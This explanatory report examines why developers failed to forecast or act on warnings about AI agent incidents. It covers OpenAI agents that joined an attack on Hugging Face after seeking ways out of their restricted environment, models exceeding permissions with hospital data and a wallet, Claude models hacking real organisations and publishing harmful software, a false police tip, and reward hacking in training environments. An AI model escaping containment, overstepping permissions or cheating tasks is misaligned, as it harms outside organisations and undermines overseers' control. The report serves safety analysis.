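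When a forecast of calculator hacking is 21 times too low, the developer needs a better method or a wider range of estimates. Sometimes there is no forecast because nobody thought of the harm or tested the conditions in which it occurs. Then the developer needs a longer list of harms and more varied tests. Better forecasting won't help when people have a correct warning and don't act on it, as sometimes happens.

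OpenAI expected its controls to keep the agents off the internet during a cybersecurity test. But about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI learned of the breach a week later.

No published forecast could have predicted how many agents would do this, because OpenAI's deployment simulations covered ChatGPT conversations and ordinary coding work. But people also failed to act on evidence that could have led them to make such a forecast. Unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during training, and weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff had seen the long-running model look for ways out of its restricted environment. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

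**OpenAI's other published cases.** *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had described 19 incidents on a public page by mid-October. In one, a model that should have stayed within its permissions downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. In another, during a test in June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

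In both cases the model's written reasoning had included questions about whether the action was permitted or ethical. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training may have rewarded the behaviour. The general tendency was already on record in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which had collected 24 incidents from public documents by mid-June, three of them from an OpenAI blog post. The developers therefore had reason to expect more incidents, though not these particular ones.

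Late discovery also prevents anyone from checking a forecast. If OpenAI had predicted two unauthorised payments for June, its records at the end of the month would have shown none, and the forecast would have looked too pessimistic.

Detection has since become much faster. In September a research model gained limited internet access during training. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. The job still ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody still has to decide to give it.

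In cybersecurity tests of Claude, Anthropic and the partner that built the tests expected it to be working in a closed exercise, and told it that it had no internet access. A setup mistake had given it access. Anthropic found four incidents, involving four models, in which Claude got into real organisations' systems. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

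Earlier reports on Anthropic's models had described milder forms of the same two faults, recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence to suit the task, so Anthropic had foreseen this kind of behaviour. But its checks before release did not reveal that anything this severe was possible. The behaviour arose in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Nobody had tested those conditions, and Anthropic had no forecast for them.

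After the incident, it rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models in about 30 per cent. Those figures would have been very useful before the incident. They are harder to apply to real use, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

The first explanation of the incidents also needed correcting. In July Anthropic wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. When Anthropic's researchers later replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A developer who had accepted the first explanation would have predicted that clearer signs would solve the problem.

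Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, including some that US government agencies run. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when people expected it to stop. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

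These actions were much less serious than the attacks, and the tendency was again already known. Of the 24 public incidents that METR had collected by June, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models. Anthropic could reasonably have forecast that agents with internet access would sometimes go beyond their instructions. With a rate for such behaviour and the number of runs, it could have calculated how many incidents to expect and weighed them against the value of leaving internet access open.

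**The UK institute's test.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. This was safe only if the model stayed within the exercise, but it tried to attack real people outside it. Anthropic had already reported both of the underlying faults in earlier models. Those reports offered evidence for a forecast, but they concerned milder behaviour, and a tester could not have used them to estimate how often such attacks would occur in this exercise.

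The clearest example of an ignored warning comes from training. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects, but has not established, that such flaws contributed to the later incidents.

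The dismissals are understandable, because reviewers who see many false alarms learn to expect them. Anthropic is tightening the conditions for dismissing a warning. A supplier could also have a second person re-examine a random sample of dismissed warnings each week. If 5 of 100 sampled warnings are correct, and reviewers have dismissed 2,000 in total, about 100 real problems probably remain in the system.
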